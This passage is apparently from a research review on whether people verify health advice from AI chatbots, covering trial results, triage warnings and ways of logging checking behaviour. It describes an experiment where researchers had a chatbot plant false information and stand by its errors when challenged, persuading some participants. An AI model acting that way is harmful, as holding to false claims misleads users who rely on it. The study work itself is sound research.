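| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

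People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%.

Some of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a user who mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

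Two people given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, got opposite advice. Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to rest in a dark room. Doctors ask whether a headache was sudden because the answer matters, but a patient may not know to mention it.

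Ramesh and colleagues studied metacognitive demands, the effort of monitoring and directing one's own thinking, and their findings help explain why people leave things out. Eight of the 15 participants didn't know what to put in the empty text box, and 11 had trouble describing bodily sensations in words the chatbot would understand. Participants then had to pick out what mattered from long replies. Some read only the bold headings or the closing summary, which could easily omit an exception.

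### What the trial leaves open about checking

Bean and colleagues didn't log whether people checked the chatbot's suggestions. When someone left out a condition that the chatbot had correctly named, they might have looked it up and rejected it, doubted it without checking, or not noticed it.

Participants weren't very good at picking out the relevant conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, nearly the same result as picking from the suggestions at random.

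The comparison group's success suggests that ordinary web sources could have helped chatbot users choose. But the comparison group searched instead of using a chatbot, and someone who already has a plausible answer may search differently, for instance by looking up only the condition the chatbot named first.

Opening a citation wouldn't have exposed the gallstones error either. The chatbot was wrong because the user had left out a detail, so a reliable page on indigestion would have matched its answer. To catch the error, she would have had to check which symptoms the chatbot was using as well as its sources. Ramesh and colleagues propose a panel that lists the symptoms the chatbot has taken into account and lets the user correct them. They haven't tested it, but it would at least have shown her that the location of her pain was missing.

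### Newer models and real patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI told the *New York Times*, whose report The Star reprinted, that its current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should draw out some of the missing symptoms, but it is less clear whether they also help people choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The trial's researchers write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

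A larger trial may help settle this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with ordinary web search, again using written scenarios. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have come out as of December 2026.

Researchers have begun to study chatbots with real patients under close supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. The physicians did not need to stop any conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history. Patients also had little reason to check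 the chatbot themselves because a physician was already doing so.

### Do imagined symptoms predict what people do with real ones?

Vignettes, the written scenarios that participants imagine themselves in, are useful because everyone starts with the same facts, the researchers know the right answer, and nobody is harmed by following bad advice. Bean and colleagues could compare their four groups only because every group faced the same ten cases.

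A vignette includes information that patients have to work out for themselves and leaves out information that they would have. Participants in the trial could reread a tidy description of their symptoms, but they couldn't press the sore spot, remember what happened last time or notice the pain getting worse. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design also left out the urgency and stress of a frightening symptom.

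Some of Zheng and colleagues' participants added details about their own moods and habits that weren't in the script. This may have made their behaviour more realistic, but it also meant that people given the same scenario were no longer dealing with quite the same problem.

Saying "I would seek a second opinion" is also much easier than getting one, because cost and waiting times can stop people from seeing a doctor. For the four wrong answers with usable figures, between 74% and 89% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants said they would seek one. That is well above the 58% in KFF's poll who saw a provider after using AI for physical health, although a second opinion could also come from a website.

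Much of the field shares this weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms rests largely on their intentions. Studies of real users can have the same problem. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compared users of the questionnaire and conversational versions of their company's triage tool, but they too measured the care people intended to seek.

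*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that covered both patients' intentions and the care they received after using an AI symptom checker. A similar study of chatbots could show how often people who plan to check an answer actually do so, and for which symptoms.

Until then, vignettes are probably better for comparing designs than for estimating how many people check. Imagining a symptom may raise the share of people who say they would check, but if it does so equally for every design, the difference between designs is still informative. That assumption is weakest for warnings about danger, because a real patient may be frightened before the warning appears.

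### Stronger prompts for riskier questions

Denecke and Gabarron recommend, but did not test, warnings that fit the symptom, prompts to seek a second opinion when the risk is high, and automatic escalation for signs of an emergency. General cautions can change where people start looking, as Zhou and colleagues' cards did for medical questions. A symptom-specific warning, such as "call an ambulance now if the pain spreads to your arm", also gives the reader an action to take.

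The idea is most likely to fail at the first step, when the chatbot has to recognise the risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it recommended that some patients with impending respiratory failure be seen in 24 to 48 hours. It also judged only 35% of the non-urgent cases correctly.

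OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it keeps updating the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the test, so the rate of triage failure in ordinary use may be lower. But a chatbot that shows a strong prompt only when it classifies a case as urgent will not show it in the emergencies it misclassifies.

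The alternative is to show the prompt whenever someone mentions certain symptoms, whatever the chatbot thinks of the case. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache with visual disturbance, and 20 of them need urgent care. A chatbot that recognises 48% of emergencies would prompt about ten of the 20. A fixed rule would prompt all 20, along with 980 people who don't need it, most of whom probably have migraine. Even if the chatbot raised no false alarms of its own, the fixed rule would do more good than harm as long as:

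harm of missing one emergency > 980 ÷ 10 = 98 × harm of one needless prompt

That condition is easy to meet if a needless prompt takes someone a minute to read. It is much harder to meet if the prompt sends people to a crowded emergency department, so a prompt that appears this often should require something small, such as answering two questions about the headache.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, similarly argues for asking questions first. When a user writes only "I feel dizzy", a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency warnings leaves them unsure what to do now. A few targeted questions with a brief safety warning may help more. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the chatbot should send them to emergency care at once, whereas someone who skipped a meal and recovered quickly may need only a little advice. But the chatbot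 must ask only a few questions. One of Ramesh and colleagues' participants was so overwhelmed by a list of questions that they asked for one at a time.

Prompts that appear only on some answers may also mislead people about the rest. Ramesh and colleagues' chatbot only sometimes wrote that it wasn't a doctor. When the disclaimer was missing, some participants wondered whether the chatbot had moved from giving information to giving guidance. A system that warns only about risky questions could likewise lead people to think that answers without a warning need no checking.

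The ibuprofen question might well get no warning, because it mentions no alarming symptom. When a question is about a medicine, the chatbot may therefore need to ask about the person's other medicines and illnesses before deciding how strong the prompt should be.

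## How should researchers record whether people check?

Researchers can measure checking most completely by recording what the screen showed, which pages the person opened anywhere in the browser, and what they decided. Each of these records alone misses some checks or counts other things as checks, so the same person can be classified as checking in one study but not in another that used a different record.

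### One session, eight records

Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks about ibuprofen and three source cards appear above the answer. She spends four seconds reading the card for a national health service page, without hovering over it or clicking. Then she opens another tab, searches for "ibuprofen ramipril" and spends two minutes on a page she finds. It says that people who take ramipril and a diuretic need medical advice before taking ibuprofen, so she doesn't take any until she can phone a pharmacist.

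| Method | What it would record | Did she check? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question about opening the chatbot's sources | She opened none | No |
| Survey question about looking anything up | She searched the web | Yes |
| Click log inside the chatbot | No clicks on sources | No |
| Hover log inside the chatbot | No hovers over sources | No |
| Time on page | The chatbot's page stayed open for about three minutes | Only if a long visit counts |
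| Browser extension that lists pages | A results page and a health page | Yes |
| Eye tracker on the chatbot's page | Four seconds on a source card | She looked at a source, but the search is missing |
| Final decision | She did not follow the answer | Unclear |

Researchers who logged only clicks would conclude that a user who checked the evidence without clicking had ignored it, even if she checked more thoroughly than someone who opened a card and closed it again.

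### What people say they did

Asking people is often the only practical way to learn whether they phoned a pharmacist or checked the leaflet in the box. But people forget, and a broad question can make an occasional habit look like a regular one. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% of respondents said they verify chatbot answers some but not all of the time, which doesn't show how often they do it.

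Asking after each answer leaves less to memory. Villavicencio and colleagues did this in their experiment on medical questions and also logged what participants did, which allows a direct comparison. These are the figures for people who saw no uncertainty marks:

| | Said they based their answer on it | Did it, according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 48% (chatbot right), 57% (chatbot wrong) | 34% |
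| The chatbot's links | 54% (chatbot right), 48% (chatbot wrong) | 56% |

The two records roughly agree about links but not about searches. Some participants may have claimed searches they never made, or the log may have covered only the page's built-in search panel and missed searches in a separate tab, like the woman's. The comparison is also inexact because someone can open a link and then base her answer on something else, and because the published link-click figures don't fully agree.

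People can also underreport how often they check. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the browser record showed that more people checked every time than said they did. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that everyone exaggerates.

### Clicks, hovers and time

A click on a source is a definite act that software can easily record. But a click log misses people who get what they need from a preview, and it includes pages that someone opened by mistake and closed at once. A few people who click often can also distort the total, as two interns did in the National Library of Medicine pilot.

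Hover logs record some people who read a preview without clicking, but they also record accidental hovers and are of little use on phones. Researchers could count only hovers that last at least, say, half a second, which would exclude many accidental ones but also some quick glances at a familiar name.

Time on page is the weakest of these measures, because careful reading, confusion and time away from the screen all increase it. It can also hide real differences. In the eye-tracking experiment by Cho and Lim, time on page was the same for every layout, but the time students spent looking at the sources differed.

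### An extension that lists visited pages

Yazan and colleagues didn't want to ask participants after every question whether they had used another source, because participants might tire of being asked or answer incompletely. Instead, they wrote a Chrome browser extension that recorded the address of the active tab from the start of the first question to the end of the last. It did not record pointer movements or anything participants did within a page. Participants could see the recorded addresses and remove any of them.

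The researchers sorted the pages into AI tools (including AI search summaries) and everything else. Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages, so a log kept inside the chatbot would have missed nearly all of this checking. The survey page separately recorded presses of its "Web Search" button, which would have shown some of the searches but not which pages people opened from the results.

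The extension doesn't record searches on a phone, and the researchers think some participants may have used a separate browser window to avoid being recorded. It also can't show whether anyone read a page. The published definitions seem to count the Google results page itself as a non-AI page, so someone who pressed the button, glanced at the results and closed the tab would count as having checked. Reading the results can be a useful check, but a study should report it separately from opening one of the listed pages.

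A pilot also led the researchers to change what the button opened. It first opened a simple version of the search engine DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but participants left it for Google, so the researchers switched to Google's web-only results, which also omit AI summaries. If they had logged only button clicks, they could have mistaken a dislike of the search engine for a lack of interest in checking.

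### What an eye tracker adds

An eye tracker would record the four seconds the woman spent looking at the source card, which the click and hover logs both missed. It can't show whether she understood the card, and a long look can be a sign of difficulty. Researchers also have to decide how much looking counts as checking. In Cho and Lim's experiment, every student looked at a source at least once on every screen, so if one glance were enough, the rate of checking would be 100%.

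Researchers who use eye trackers draw invisible boxes around the parts of the screen they want to study. Cho and Lim's layouts needed different numbers of boxes: seven for the chips, four each for the cards and the panel, and two for the bare links. Treating each box as a separate observation would have given 161 observations for the chips (7 × 23 students) and 46 for the links (2 × 23), although the same 23 students saw both. The results for the chips would have seemed better supported just because that layout had more boxes.

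Averaging the boxes would also have overstated how long students took to find a source. Suppose a student first looks at one chip after 3 seconds, another after 12 and a third after 30. The average is 15 seconds, but she found a source after 3. Cho and Lim therefore merged all the source boxes on a screen into one. A look at any of them counted once, and each student had one set of measurements per layout, for a total of 92 sets (23 students × 4 layouts).

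Merging also reduced, but didn't eliminate, the effect of errors in the tracker. The tracker's average error was about the size of the smallest chips. When the researchers enlarged the boxes to allow for this, the cards were still the first sources people found, but the recorded time on chips rose because the larger boxes included the text around them.

A merged measure can't show which source a student read. Someone who studied the one relevant card could have the same total as someone who skimmed three irrelevant ones. Researchers studying claim–source mapping would have to keep the boxes separate and still treat each student as one person in the analysis.

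### What the final decision leaves out

A person's final decision shows whether they relied on the answer, but not whether they checked it. The woman left the ibuprofen alone because of what she had read, but someone else might leave it alone because they dislike chatbots. On a yes-or-no question, a person who ignores the chatbot and tosses a coin will on average reject half of its wrong answers, and half of its right ones, without checking anything.

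Researchers also have to decide whether the answer was right for the person in the scenario. The sentence about taking ibuprofen for a few days is true for many people, but if researchers marked it correct for that reason, they would record the woman's sensible decision as underreliance.

### Can an action log reveal overreliance?

Some researchers hope to spot overreliance as it happens from the way people scroll, type and paste. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's replies and looked for patterns in the logs of 77 people. They recruited them from two universities, and the average age was 22. None of the three tasks was about health:

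- **Ranking.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
- **Summary.** They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version had 11 errors, such as "cells" in place of "particulates" as the thing a sneeze flushes out.
- **Trip.** They planned a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave 20 pieces of false information, including wrong admission prices.

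The researchers instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if anyone challenged them. For the summary and trip tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

One browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses on the task page and the chatbot's page. It could also record that someone had switched to another tab, but the published list of actions doesn't include the address of the page they went to. Yazan and colleagues' extension recorded addresses but no actions.

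A program cut each log into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar stretches together, which produced 154 groups. The researchers kept 54 groups in which the overreliance scores were similar in the main data and in data they had held back. Of those, 18 were associated with significantly high or low overreliance. They described five patterns:

| Pattern | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
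|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting the task | Summary, trip | – | Scrolled through the task page first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits in specific places |
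| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, then typed a follow-up question | – |

Researchers can't yet use these patterns to identify a person who is overrelying. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the patterns would classify someone correctly, and they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They also used the held-back data to choose which groups to keep, so the agreement within those groups isn't an independent test.

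The number of stretches may make the evidence look stronger than it is. A new stretch began every second, so a 15-minute task gives nearly 900 ten-second stretches per person, all with the same overreliance score. If the statistical tests treated these as separate observations, they had the problem that Cho and Lim avoided by merging their boxes.

Copying and pasting also partly measures the same outcome. A person who writes a short itinerary will include less false information than one who pastes in whole paragraphs of it, even if she hasn't noticed a single error.

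The hesitation pattern seems the most relevant to health. Nine people showed it, and some of them doubted the chatbot's ranking, questioned it and then gave in. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". Liu and colleagues interpret this as people noticing a possible problem but failing to look for outside sources. However, the ranking task didn't allow outside sources, and the summary task didn't allow search engines. Only the trip task let people check as the woman did.

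An action log would also be harder to interpret for health questions. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet has no document to paste into, so the copying pattern would rarely appear. The extension recorded any gap of more than three seconds without input as idleness, so the log would look the same whether someone was reading a warning closely or had left the room.

### Does recording change what people do?

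People often behave differently when they know they are being observed, but most of the evidence comes from economic games played for money. *How we browse* (2021) examined, among other questions, whether people browse the web differently when they know they are being recorded. The researchers recorded 31 people's browsing continuously for 14 days. This design can show whether browsing changes as people get used to the recording software, but steady browsing could mean either that the recording had no effect or that its effect never wore off.

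Recording can also change who takes part. Most people who started Yazan and colleagues' survey left after the introduction, and the researchers attribute this to the extension. Those who stayed may have been less worried about privacy than most people, and nobody knows whether such people check more or less than others.

Asking people to think aloud can interfere with the task. In Liu and colleagues' pilot tests, participants stopped talking when nobody supervised them, and supervision made the task more mentally demanding. The researchers dropped the method and asked people afterwards how they had reached their answers, but their accounts were sometimes vague.

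The instructions and tools in an experiment may matter more than the recording. In one of He and Liu's two essay experiments, people had to cite at least four sources, and they opened far more sources than people in the other. The citation rule may not explain the whole difference between the experiments, but it gave people an obvious reason to open sources.

Tutorials and search buttons probably encourage checking too. Yazan and colleagues introduced the "Web Search" button in a tutorial. After each question, they also asked participants how difficult the question had been for the chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot could be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues asked participants after each question which sources they had used, and suspect the prominent search tools on screen drew attention to checking. Neither experiment had a comparison group without these features, so the size of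 the effect is unknown.

An experiment could measure whether a tutorial on checking leads more people to check. Everyone would see the same health answers, but only half the participants would get the tutorial. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who check would take about 360 people in each group. Researchers could test the consent notice in a similar way. One version would state that the study records which pages people visit, and the other would add that the study is about checking.

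### Logs that reveal an illness

A list of visited pages can reveal a person's health problem even without their name attached. The address of a results page usually contains the search terms, so the woman's log would show which drugs she was asking about. Recording typed text is riskier. Liu and colleagues' software joined keystrokes into strings of text, which poses little risk when the topic is a trip to Copenhagen, but in a health study it would record people's symptoms. Counting keystrokes without recording the text would usually be enough.

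Letting people delete entries, as Yazan and colleagues did, gives them some control but can bias the results. If people remove the pages about their most embarrassing complaints, the log will undercount checking for those complaints. The extension could record how many entries someone deleted without keeping the addresses, so researchers would at least know how much was missing.

Showing people what an extension records may also make them more cautious. *Watching Them Watching Me* (2017) describes how people reacted to extensions that reveal web tracking. They became more concerned about privacy, although feeling protected by the extension eased some of that concern. Some suspected the extension itself of tracking them, and an extension that records whether people check would in fact do so.

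The simplest way to protect participants' privacy is to collect less data. Yazan and colleagues' main analysis needed only the number of AI and non-AI pages each person visited per question. A browser extension could sort pages into categories on the participant's own computer, such as sources the chatbot cited, search results, health services and other AI tools, and send the researchers only the category and the time. The researchers could not then check whether a page supported the answer. Recording full page addresses is less risky when the scenario is invented, though some people may also look up their own health problems.

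### What the companies have published

Chatbot companies can record source clicks on a far larger scale than any experiment, but as of December 2026 none appears to have published how often users open the sources behind health answers. The nearest figure, the click rate of about 1% for Google's AI summaries, covers all subjects, not only health.

If a company did publish how often users open sources, readers would also need to know how many answers had sources to open. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to mental health questions and found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's AI summaries and 0.3% of answers from Perplexity, an AI search service. Suppose users opened a source after 50 of 1,000 ChatGPT answers. That would be 5% of all the answers but, if 14.5% had no citations, 5.8% of those with a source.

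Clicks per link would be even harder to compare. For questions in English, the median answer from each service had 10 to 12 citations, but ChatGPT's average was 32 because a few answers had very many. Those answers would lower ChatGPT's clicks per link even if its users opened sources as often as everyone else. The number of links also varies within a service. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a Google medical summary could have up to 38 sources.

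A chatbot's log would also not include the woman's search in another tab. A company that ran both the chatbot and the search engine could connect the two records, but it would then have much more information about her health.

### A minimum record

Studies would be easier to compare if each one recorded the same four things for every answer:

| Record | Details to include | The woman's session |
|---|---|---|
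| What the screen showed | The answer, any warning, and the number, type and position of the source cues | Three cards above the answer and no warning |
| What she opened, and where | Cited sources, search results, other pages and other AI tools, with times | No cited source, then a results page and a health page in another tab |
| Whether the answer was right | Whether it was right for this person, and whether the cited pages supported it | True for many people but wrong for her |
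| What she decided | Whether she followed the answer, rejected it or put off the decision | Waited to ask a pharmacist |

Researchers should record checks separately for each person and each answer, so that many clicks by one person aren't mistaken for checking by many people. A short question at the end of the session could cover checks made through phone calls, leaflets and searches on other devices. This question should come last because asking earlier could prompt more checks.

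The published study should also include the consent notice, the tutorial and any rule about citing sources. Without them, readers can't judge how much of the checking the study itself encouraged.
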